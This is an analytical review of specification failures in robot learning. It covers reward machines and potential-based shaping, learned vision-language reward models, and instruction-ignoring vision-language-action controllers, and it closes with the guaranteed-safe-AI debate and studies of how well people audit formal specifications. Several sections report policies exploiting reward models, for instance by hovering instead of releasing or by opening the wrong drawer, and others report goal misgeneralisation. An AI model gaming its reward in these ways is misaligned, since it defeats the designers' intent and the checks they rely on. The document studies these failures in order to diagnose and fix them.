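The option for getting coffee learns to use the near machine. The higher-level policy can't correct this, because it can choose whether to get coffee but not where.

Learning over the joint state of environment and machine avoids the problem. In ordinary Q-learning, the estimated value of taking action $a$ in environment state $s$ and machine state $u$ moves towards

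$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s', u', a').$$

On the step where the robot gets coffee, $u'$ is the "has coffee" state and $s'$ includes the robot's position. The second term is the value of having coffee at that position, which is higher near the office. The option's update on the same step contains only the reward and the bonus, so the distance to the office does not affect its training.

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning over the joint state converges to an optimal policy for the machine's reward, provided the robot keeps trying every action in every state. To speed up learning, they compute after each step the reward and next machine state that would have followed from every machine state, and train on all of these results. If the robot enters the office without coffee, it also learns how to reach the office when it has coffee.

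In one experiment, a simulated cheetah-like robot ran back and forth between two points. It completed about 9 laps per episode with joint learning and about 6 with the hierarchical method. The hierarchical policy ran at full speed until it reached each point, overshot, and lost time turning round. The joint policy slowed down before each turn. The outcome "at point A" includes arrivals at many different speeds.

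In a second task, the robot had to run in one direction past several checkpoints to a distant finish. The hierarchical method did best because arriving at each checkpoint at full speed also suits the next stage. Frequent rewards also matter. On the lap task, a standard algorithm that used the joint state without the extra training data was no better than random after 30 million steps. So engineers have a good reason to divide tasks, and doing so is safe when finishing one stage quickly doesn't make the next one worse.

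### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping supplements the task's own reward with bonuses for progress. A poorly designed bonus can change the task. If the kitchen robot gets a bonus of 1 each time it picks up a glass, it can earn more by repeatedly putting the glass down and picking it up again than by finishing.

Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ that estimates how promising each state is, and adds

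$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero in every terminal state, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. All policies that start in the same state receive this amount, so the optimal policies stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment or the reward, no other form of step-by-step bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates this converse.

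For the glass, let $\Phi$ be 1 while the robot holds it and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The robot gets a reward of 0.9 for picking the glass up. Putting it down on the next step gives a reward of $-1$, which discounting reduces to $-0.9$, so the rewards for the cycle sum to zero.

The condition on terminal states is easy to violate. If a time limit ends the episode while the robot is holding the glass, and $\Phi$ is still 1 in that final state, the robot gets extra reward for failing with the glass in its hand.

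Shaping does not change which behavior is optimal for the problem it is added to. The 9-step route therefore stays optimal when the designer adds shaping to the whole task, but if the designer adds it only to the reward for `exit-room`, the near door is still optimal for that skill.

This protection makes it fairly safe to use an unreliable source of advice. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model to supply the potential. A wrong potential may slow learning, but it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The method still needs a correct underlying reward, because the shaping terms alone give every policy the same total and so can't favour any behaviour. Systems without a true reward have to use the model's score as the reward, so errors in the score can change which policies are optimal.

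### Faults in the automaton

Joint learning and potential-based shaping both preserve the reward machine's objective, including any mistakes in it. The following faults occur even when every label is correct.

**A transition is missing.** A reward machine for "wash the glass, then put it away" moves to its second state when the glass is washed. If the designer leaves out the transition back to the first state when the glass gets dirty again, the machine stays in the second state, and the robot earns the full reward for putting away a dirty glass.

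**The machine's state doesn't record a violation.** The designer of the coffee task might keep "office and no decoration" on the last transition but leave out the transitions that end the episode when the robot steps on a decoration. The remaining condition tests only the robot's final step, so the robot can step on several decorations along the way and still collect the reward at the office.

**The robot can earn the same reward repeatedly.** Suppose a reward machine gives a reward of 1 whenever a toy enters the toy box and ends the episode when all three toys are inside. Picking up a toy and dropping it in take one step each. With a discount factor of 0.9, putting all three toys away earns at most 2.2, while taking one toy out and putting it back forever earns 4.7. Toro Icarte and colleagues' lap task deliberately uses the same kind of loop because the robot should keep going.

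The reward machine for the coffee task gives zero reward both for breaking a decoration and for never delivering the coffee. If something blocks the way to the office, a policy that breaks a decoration earns the same reward as one that waits. If the designer then adds a small penalty for each step, breaking a decoration becomes the best policy, because it ends the episode and stops the penalties.

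The last fault is in the designer's machine, although it can look like an error in shaping. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials automatically from the machine. With these potentials, the robot receives 0.9 for breaking a decoration at the start, and a robot that wanders forever receives 0.09 at every step, which also adds up to 0.9 after discounting. The two policies were already equal in the designer's machine, and shaping added the same amount to both.

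### Tasks that require counting

Some tasks have no correct reward machine. Suppose the robot must put back as many plates as it took out. A machine with $k$ states must reach the same state for two different numbers of plates taken out, both between 0 and $k$, and from then on it rewards the same behavior in both cases. A designer can build a machine that works up to any fixed number of plates, but not one that works for every number.

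*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the automaton with a formula that can store values. After each event, a monitor rewrites the formula to describe what remains to be done. For the plates, one rule would add 1 to a stored number whenever the robot takes a plate, and another would subtract 1 whenever it returns one. The policy takes the current formula and the environment state as input, just as it takes $u$ in a reward machine.

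The researchers tested this in a gridworld where the robot reads a number $N$, visits two places, and then visits a third $N$ times. The robot learned the task for every $N$ from 1 to 10. They compared their method with *Counting Reward Automata* (2023), an earlier extension that adds counters to reward machines. It worked only up to $N = 3$, because its designer has to list every number the robot might read and the researchers had stopped at 3. The comparison therefore measures how much a designer has to write down, not how well the robot learns. When the researchers hid the formula's state from the policy, the policy failed to learn reliably even with $N$ fixed at 1.

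A formula with stored numbers can have infinitely many states, so the convergence guarantee for joint learning no longer applies in general. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that more precise specifications should reduce misspecification, but they don't test this in their experiments. For most household tasks, a machine with finitely many states is probably enough in principle. The greater risk is that the machine becomes so large that a designer simplifies it, for example by giving the full reward after five plates, however many the robot took out.

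### Learned success detectors

In the cases so far, somebody wrote the condition for success. Many robot skills are instead trained on the score that a vision-language model assigns to a video of the attempt.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each model received the instruction and the video, and scored the final result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The paper's own model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data, by 0.91.

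An average error below one point can still include serious mistakes. Gemini Robotics-ER gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed, and only 2 to one that opened it. It also gave a 5 to a video in which the robot was told to move a toy monkey on top of a yellow towel but ended with the gripper still holding the monkey above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe this video, its description had the gripper lowering the toy onto the towel. They suggest that in such cases the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence.

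These scores don't reward a skill for letting go of the monkey. Holding it over the towel already earns the maximum score, and releasing it could lower the score if the monkey rolls off. A planner would then record that the monkey is on the towel and the hand is empty, and its next `pick-up` would fail.

Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with different sources of reward. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

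| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The 10% for Gemini Robotics-ER is what we would expect if the robot had learned to hover, but inconsistent scores could also have kept it from learning much. Lee and colleagues don't report which happened.

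Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) separate these two explanations in *SOLE-R1*. They trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks with a model's score as the only reward, and compared the model's progress estimates with true progress. A high estimate with little true progress indicates that the policy is exploiting the scores. If both are low, the scores were probably too flat or noisy to learn from. With GPT-5 and Gemini as reward models, failures were mainly of the first kind, and the robots reached 50% success on only 7 and 5 tasks, respectively. With SOLE-R1, a model trained for this purpose, they reached it on 24, and failures were more often of the second kind. Across all the models, a common mistake was to reward closeness or alignment without completion, as with the monkey.

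The scoring model's training data matters a great deal. A version of SOLE-R1 trained only on expert videos, augmented with simple reversals, was much easier to exploit. Similarly, the average error of Lee and colleagues' smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 when they left out the failures they had created by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with different instructions. A stricter threshold can also help. *VLAW* (2026) greatly reduced false positives by counting an attempt as successful only if the model assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8, though this wouldn't catch a mistake the model makes with confidence.

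### When success and the wrong behaviour rise together

In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found that a scoring model's accuracy correlated strongly (0.83) with the success of the policies trained on it. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a policy can get better at its task while also doing more of the wrong thing. In their simulation, a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. They trained the robot's policy on scores from Robometer, another learned reward model, and recorded which drawer the robot actually opened. Before training, it opened the middle drawer in 17% of attempts, and in another 14% it failed and opened the upper drawer further.

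| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The effect carried over to a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion.

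Robometer's accuracy looks good because most failed attempts achieve very little and are easy to recognise. It ranks a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failed attempt opened the upper drawer, the rate falls to 54%, close to chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result about training that penalises departures from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The optimal policy gives each trajectory $\tau$ a probability proportional to

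$$\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average of the attempts it can replace. On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Training therefore turned low-scoring failures into both. The model doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer to the right one for this to happen.

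This gives a check that requires only labeling and scoring attempts by the untrained policy, then comparing the average score for each label. In all nine studies, the check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, and seven of the predictions were made before training. In a stacking task with a decoy cube, it flagged one of three arrangements. Training on Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

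The test for misspecification is whether better optimisation makes the outcome worse. This is hard to judge for the drawer result because successes and wrong-drawer failures rose by about the same amount, so the answer depends on how much harm a mistake does. If opening the wrong drawer only wastes time, the training was worthwhile. If it does as much harm as a success does good, the training achieved nothing, and if the wrong drawer holds something dangerous, the training made the robot worse.

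Luo and colleagues also tested a repair. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original position, re-rendered the images, and had Robometer score the new ones. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points, while success rose by 14.1. But the repair also hides every other change to those objects. If the robot knocks over a vase while opening the correct drawer, the vase is upright again in the images Robometer scores.

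## Controllers that do not follow the plan they are given

Suppose the planner has everything right. The kitchen domain includes the predicate `broken`, the goal forbids breakage, and the plan puts the plate in the sink before the glass. The controller receives the first step, "put the plate in the sink", but the robot picks up the glass. In nearly all the demonstrations the controller learned from, people had put the glass in first.

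Many current controllers are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output robot actions. They mostly learn by imitation, where people operate the robot and training adjusts the model until it reproduces their actions. This training doesn't check whether the model uses the instruction to choose those actions.

### Why a controller can do without the instruction

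Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace the problem to how people collect demonstrations. An operator usually repeats one task many times in one scene, so the scene alone reveals the task. Let $v$ be the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The information that the instruction and the action share, beyond what the scene already shows, has an upper limit:

$$I(a; \ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

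Here $H(\ell \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. If each scene has only one task, it is zero. If half the kitchen demonstrations start with the plate and half with the glass, it is 1 bit. If 95% start with the glass, it is 0.29 bits, and a controller that ignores the instruction still picks up the right item 95% of the time.

To see how far the scene alone can take a controller, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA without any instructions on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. These are the success rates:

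| LIBERO tasks | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Only the Goal tasks pair the same scene with several different instructions, so a high score on the other three groups of tasks is almost no evidence that a controller follows instructions.

Lian and colleagues say the limit prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction. This seems too strong, because the limit means only that the demonstrations don't penalise a model for ignoring the instruction. A model may still use the instruction, perhaps because of its earlier training on images and text.

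### When the instruction and the habit conflict

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, kept LIBERO's scenes and asked for a different task that was also possible in each scene. They counted how often the robot completed the requested task and how often it completed the one from training. These are averages over four groups of tasks:

| Model | Completes the requested task | Completes the training task |
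| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| $\pi_0$ | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13.2% | 60.9% |

All three models succeed on more than 94% of the original tasks. ($\pi_{0.5}$ dates from 2025, but *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes it as still widely used as a base for fine-tuning.)

Fang and colleagues' remedy compares the model's action with that of a second model that is given only the scene, and amplifies the difference. This reduced how often $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the training task from 60.9% of attempts to 36.2%, but increased how often it completed the requested task only from 13.2% to 21.7%. Most of the attempts that no longer ended in the training task failed.

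One reason may be that the instruction itself can trigger a habit learned in training. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLAs by swapping the requested object with another one and, separately, by asking for a different object in an unchanged scene. Three models went to the same place whatever the instruction was. The other three, all from the $\pi$ family, did respond to the instruction, but mostly by going to where the requested object had been during training, even when it was no longer there.

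In $\pi_{0.5}$, the instruction influences the action by two routes. The part of the network that generates actions reads the instruction directly, and it also reads the output of the part that processes the image, which has itself read the object's name. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time and counted how often the gripper reached the moved object in 200 attempts. The unmodified model reached it 29 times, compared with 64 times when the direct route was blocked and none when the route through the image was blocked. The model can thus find the moved object and partly uses that ability, but the direct route steers the arm toward the object's old location.

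In the original scenes, 199 of 200 attempts stayed on target with the direct route blocked, because both routes lead to the same place. When objects had been moved, strengthening the image route while suppressing the direct one raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining. Strengthening the whole instruction, as Fang and colleagues do, strengthens both routes.

### Waypoints that hardly affect the actions

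A planner can also send positions instead of words to the controller. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) built such a system from $\pi_{0.5}$ in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*. Its planner outputs a list of waypoints, each with a target arm position $q$, a gripper state and a number of steps. The controller turns each waypoint into motor commands, but it also has access to the camera images and the original instruction.

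Xie and colleagues measured the waypoints' influence by erasing the target position, that is, replacing it with the arm's current position. The controller $\pi_L$ generates its actions from random noise $\epsilon$, so they compared the effect of changing the waypoint by $\delta$ with the effect of drawing new noise $\epsilon'$:

$$S(\delta) = \frac{\operatorname{med}\,\lVert \pi_L(q+\delta;\epsilon) - \pi_L(q;\epsilon)\rVert}{\operatorname{med}\,\lVert \pi_L(q;\epsilon') - \pi_L(q;\epsilon)\rVert}.$$

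Erasing the target position changed the controller's actions by 0.6% of the noise effect. Swapping the main camera image changed them by 281% of the noise effect, and swapping the instruction by 158%. Adding four steps to a waypoint's duration changed them by 19%, so the controller was using part of the plan. Across 500 attempts at LIBERO's Long tasks, erasing every target position did not lower the success rate.

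The obvious fix is to feed the target into every layer of the controller, but this made the robot much worse:

| How the controller receives the target | Effect of erasing it on the actions | Success with the plan intact | Drop in success when erased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As an extra input | 0.6% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| In every layer, without limits | 348% | 15% | 14 points |
| In every layer, with limits | 42.6% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

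The distance from the arm to the target is roughly the sum of the movements that the controller has to learn. If every layer receives this distance, the controller can fit the demonstrations by dividing it into steps, almost without using the images. A controller that learns this way can't correct its movements when something is slightly out of place.

The successful version limits this shortcut in three ways. The extra path for the target is active only during the early, coarse stage of generating an action. During training, random noise makes the target approximate, and a blank replaces it in 15% of cases. The controller then has to combine the target with what the cameras show.

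Even this controller does not follow its waypoints strictly. An erased target is a command to stay in place, so a robot that followed such a plan literally would fail almost every task, but this one still succeeded in about 89% of attempts. Xie and colleagues did not redirect waypoints to a different object, so their results don't show whether the controller would follow a plan that conflicts with its learned behavior. They also trained each version only once. On a real robot, the change raised successes from 46 to 51 out of 60, a difference too small to be strong evidence of improvement.

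(The paper's other improvement concerns speed. Generating a whole waypoint at a time cut planning on the real robot from 1,094 to 125 milliseconds.)

A controller can ignore a waypoint without harm if the images and the instruction lead it to the same movement anyway. Ignoring the waypoint matters when the planner chose it using information missing from both. For example, if the planner routes the arm around a glass hidden behind the kettle, a controller that ignores the waypoint may take the direct route and knock the glass over.

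### A habit that works like a goal

The robots that completed the training task instead of the requested one resemble the agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one experiment, an agent learned a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually going past the coin. The reward had always been for the coin, so the paper counts this as *goal misgeneralisation*.

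Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Even without that randomization, the agent picked up the coin more often than it would have by chance if coins had been invisible. Similarly, $\pi_{0.5}$ sometimes reaches the moved object.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a few such cases can matter so much. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which the intended goal and the substitute call for different behaviour, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far from optimal a policy may be when training stops. The paper proves that when total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that perfectly pursues the substitute can pass as fully trained. In the kitchen example, a robot that always takes the glass first is wrong in only 5% of the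 demonstrations.

One remedy is to train on the situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible result, since these expose a policy that ignores the true goal. In simulated mazes, this made goal misgeneralisation less common but didn't always prevent it. The method needs a correct reward in those rare situations. For a controller that learns by imitation, the closest equivalent is probably to demonstrate several tasks in every scene.

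The comparison with VLAs has limits. Most of them learn from demonstrations without a reward, so the intended goal is whatever the instruction asks for. It is also unclear whether their habits count as goals. A robot that finds the usual bowl and puts it away, wherever the bowl is, behaves as if it had a goal. A robot that closes its gripper at the usual place, whatever is there, has at most a location as its goal, like the agent that runs to the right. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes cases in which the word "red" directly triggers a downward movement, which is hard to call a goal.

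The written objective is correct in each case. A person who checked the kitchen's goal, domain file and plan would find no errors.

### Subgoals that the controller cannot reach

A controller can also fail because it tries to follow a plan it can't carry out. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that generates a series of images showing how the scene should look at successive moments, and a controller that tries to reach each one. The planner and controller learn separately from the same human demonstrations. The controller succeeds on 90% of single tasks when it receives images from successful demonstrations. But the planner may generate images that suit the task but that this controller can't reach, because the controller doesn't move quite as the human operator did.

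Their method, ORCHID, runs the two parts together, keeps only the runs that succeed, and trains both parts on them. To isolate the effect of matching the two parts, Grislain and colleagues compared training sets of equal size. The robot had to carry out up to five instructions in a row:

| Planner's training data | Controller's training data | Average tasks completed in a row | Distance from the last subgoal |
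| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | Demonstrations | 2.69 | 16.7 |
| Successful joint runs | Demonstrations | 2.45 | 14.6 |
| Demonstrations | Successful joint runs | 2.86 | 15.6 |
| Successful joint runs | Successful joint runs | 2.89 | 12.8 |

(The distance compares the pixels of the planned image with those of the state the robot reached.)

Retraining only the planner made its subgoals easier to reach but lowered success. An image doesn't show everything that matters, such as whether the grip is firm enough for the next movement. The retrained controller had adapted to this planner's subgoals, since its success with images from human demonstrations fell from 90.0% to 87.6%.

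After three rounds with a growing dataset, the average rose to 4.28 tasks. Grislain and colleagues call the adaptation between planner and controller a core driver of this gain. But with equal amounts of data, one round added only 0.20 tasks, so much of the remaining improvement may come from the added data.

ORCHID's filter also has a gap because it checks only whether a run completed the task. If the controller often knocks over a vase while completing the task, the planner may learn to include the fallen vase in its subgoals. The plan and the behaviour would then agree, so comparing them would no longer reveal the damage.

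Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, report a case in which adding a planner made a working system worse. The original system, LeWorldModel, predicts the results of individual actions and searches for a sequence that leads to a goal image. The researchers left it unchanged as the lower level and added an upper level that searches for intermediate subgoals. They tested both systems on pushing an object into position, with the goal 25, 50 or 75 steps away:

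| Distance to the goal | Without the upper level | With the upper level | With a restricted search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 steps | 94.0% | 89.3% | – |
| 50 steps | 52.7% | 38.7% | 64.0% |
| 75 steps | 18.0% | 15.3% | 32.7% |

To find the cause of the failures at 50 steps, Caselli and colleagues replaced the generated subgoals with real intermediate states from recorded runs. Success rose from 38.7% to 73.3%, so most of the loss came from the generated subgoals rather than the lower level.

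The upper level searches over numerical codes that stand for longer stretches of movement, looking for codes whose predicted final state is close to the goal. Some of these codes correspond to no movement in the training data. With codes from real movements, the prediction error was 0.081 for the first subgoal and 0.216 for the second. With codes chosen by the search, it was 0.347 and 0.011. The chosen plans looked excellent at the end but were poor in the middle, where the controller needed them. The same weakness lets a symbolic planner find false shortcuts when its skill descriptions are wrong.

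The last column shows the results when the search had to stay close to codes from real movements. At 50 steps, the best version also kept its first list of subgoals throughout. At 75 steps, keeping the list reduced success to 22.0%, probably because an early mistake then stays in the plan. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* favours another safeguard, a learned estimator that rejects subgoals the agent is unlikely to reach.

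### What distinguishes these failures

From the outside, all of these failures can look like a robot that didn't do as the plan said. Different evidence points to each cause:

| Cause | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The controller ignores the plan. | Changing only the plan leaves the actions almost unchanged. |
| The controller has learned a different goal. | The robot competently does something else, and can do the requested task when the usual target is absent. |
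| The controller can't reach the subgoal. | The same controller succeeds with subgoals from a successful run. |
| The controller lacks the skill. | It fails even with good subgoals and no habitual target in the scene. |

The first two causes often occur together, because a controller that ignores the instruction has to base its choice on something else. They can also occur separately. Xie and colleagues' first controller ignored its target positions but still did the right task, while the $\pi$ models used the instruction and went to the wrong place.

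Fang and colleagues provide the evidence for the second row. In one group of tasks, they removed the object the robot had handled in training and repeated the same requests. The success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so many of its earlier failures were not due to a lack of skill. For OpenVLA-OFT, success rose only from 1.1% to 14.4%. Its remaining failures could be due to a lack of skill or an inability to connect the new instruction to an object, and this test can't distinguish the two.

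### Robots that receive their plans in sentences

Two prominent current systems use a language model or VLA as the planner and pass each step to the controller in ordinary language. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. For a task such as "clean the kitchen", an upper-level model outputs the next step as text, for example "open the fridge door". A separate image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, which it replaces whenever the step changes or after four seconds. The controller receives the text, the picture and the current camera images.

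The company acknowledges that a model will often ignore language in a scene where the training data always show the same behaviour. Its researchers therefore tested requests that contradict the data, such as putting rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin after training had shown the opposite. They report that $\pi_{0.7}$ did significantly better than the company's earlier models. In another test, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge after training only on the reverse, and the generated pictures were critical to its success. The pictures make the request clearer, but they are also another translation of it, so if the generator moves a vase in the picture, the controller may move the real vase.

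Google DeepMind divides the work in a similar way. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, works out the steps, a VLA carries them out, and the reasoning model tracks progress (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Developers can connect a VLA as a tool that the reasoning model calls (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). In the previous generation, the planner gave the VLA a natural-language instruction for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025).

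A sentence can express distinctions for which a PDDL domain has no predicate, such as "gently", and a person can read it. (Some systems use instructions that a person can't read. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) mentions Helix, in which the upper model passes the controller a list of numbers.) But a sentence doesn't state what must be true before the step or what should be true afterwards. Without that information, a program can't check whether the step is applicable or whether the whole sequence reaches the goal, and it can't establish that no plan exists.

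In Google DeepMind's system, the reasoning model has to make these judgements itself. Parada describes a new benchmark that measures whether the model refuses unsafe calls to the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is unsure. The model watches the video to decide when a step is finished. Hansen and Xu report that it assigns video frames to the correct level of progress, out of five, 57.4% of the time, more often than competing models. It identifies the moment of a key event with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds, which may be fine for putting away a book but is a long time when pouring coffee.

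Xie and colleagues' planner could only output waypoints in a valid format, and the controller still ignored their target positions, so a formal interface doesn't ensure that the controller follows the plan. It does provide a fixed expected result to compare with the actual one. When the robot picks up the glass instead of the plate and puts it in the sink, the expected result is `(in-sink plate)`, but the detectors report `(in-sink glass)`. No action in this kitchen takes an item out of the sink, so the planner finds no safe way to continue and stops while the plate is still on the table.

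## Checking the specification before it is used

Nobody can read a trained controller's behavior from its weights, but the planner's goal and domain file may fit on a single page, so a person can check them for mistakes before the robot moves. This is one of the main arguments for keeping a symbolic layer. It assumes that someone who reads a formal goal can tell whether it matches the request.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

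*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious version of this argument. It proposes that a safety-critical AI system should come with a *world model* (a mathematical description of how its actions affect the world), a *safety specification* (a description of which effects are acceptable) and a *verifier*. The verifier either proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or bounds the probability that the system fails to. The AI itself can remain a black box.

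The kitchen robot has crude versions of all three. Its domain file is a world model, its goal is a specification, and a plan validator checks one against the other. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7 (everything that people might want, in all contexts). A logical formula whose predicates come from neural networks is at level 4, so the kitchen goal is at level 4 if a trained detector decides what counts as `in-sink`.

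They don't claim that writing the specification is easy. Because a measurable stand-in for "harm" can fail under optimisation, a strong planner may need a very accurate specification. The world model also limits the guarantee. If it has up to a 1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 30 steps supports only about 74% confidence ($0.99^{30}$).

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that the proposal has "just moved" the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The tool did not verify the landing itself, and by one analysis software accounts for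 only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be accurate without being exact. The model may state only that a temperature will stay below 50. A proof that works for every temperature below 50 then holds for the actual temperature. In the kitchen example, the description of `put-in-sink` could state that anything underneath *may* break. A plan that puts the plate on the glass would then fail verification, even though nobody has worked out when glass cracks. But this works only if the file has the predicate `broken`.

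In the comments on Ammann's post, a critic who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape calls it "risible" to claim that such cautious models are feasible and still informative enough to be useful. Another commenter defends the approach more modestly, arguing that if each module has a guarantee, any remaining error must come from a mismatch between the model and the world or between the specification and what people want. This seems right for a hybrid robot, and it is useful even without a full proof, but people still have to find those mismatches.

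### How well people read formal specifications

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can check formal specifications. They first looked at 25 papers that claimed such specifications are interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people other than its own authors.

Their experiment used *signal temporal logic* (STL), which describes how quantities may change over time. For example, $G_{[0,30]}(d > 1)$ means that the distance $d$ is greater than 1 at every moment from 0 to 30, while $F_{[0,30]}(d > 1)$ means that this is true at at least one of those moments. Each of the 62 participants saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case had a starting position and a specification for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, some such plan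 could lose, or no plan could meet the specification. They were in effect judging whether $G$ lies inside $W$, which here is the set of winning runs.

The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text, or decision trees. Participants first received instructions and answered practice questions with feedback, and they earned more for correct answers.

Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text. The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference either, but all the specifications were fairly short.

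Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but more often than not they misjudged those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. This is a bad habit for an auditor because a misspecified goal can usually be met by a good plan, as when someone satisfies "nothing is on the table" by carrying the dishes to the sink.

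Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little (its correlation with accuracy was 0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence can't be used to decide which of their verdicts to recheck. The less experienced participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to matter in practice.

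In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) had given students and researchers an easier task in a related logic, judging whether a single run satisfies a formula. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that accuracy was higher, but in two of the three comparable rounds people again had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to break the habit of stopping at one good plan. Some participants had to draw three winning runs that met the specification before answering "valid", or one losing run that met it before answering "invalid". One group also had software that rejected any run that violated the specification.

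| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. The overall accuracy of 65% is not an improvement on the earlier 45%, because this study offered two answers instead of three. In the group without feedback, a third of the drawn runs broke the specification. More surprisingly, when the specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They had apparently understood the rules but taken their three good runs as proof that there were no bad ones. One participant had a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

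People do better when they only need to find one example. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants with no training in logic wrote temporal-logic queries about an agent's behaviour and understood the results well. Such a query succeeds if it returns some relevant behaviour, whereas validating a goal requires ruling out every bad plan.

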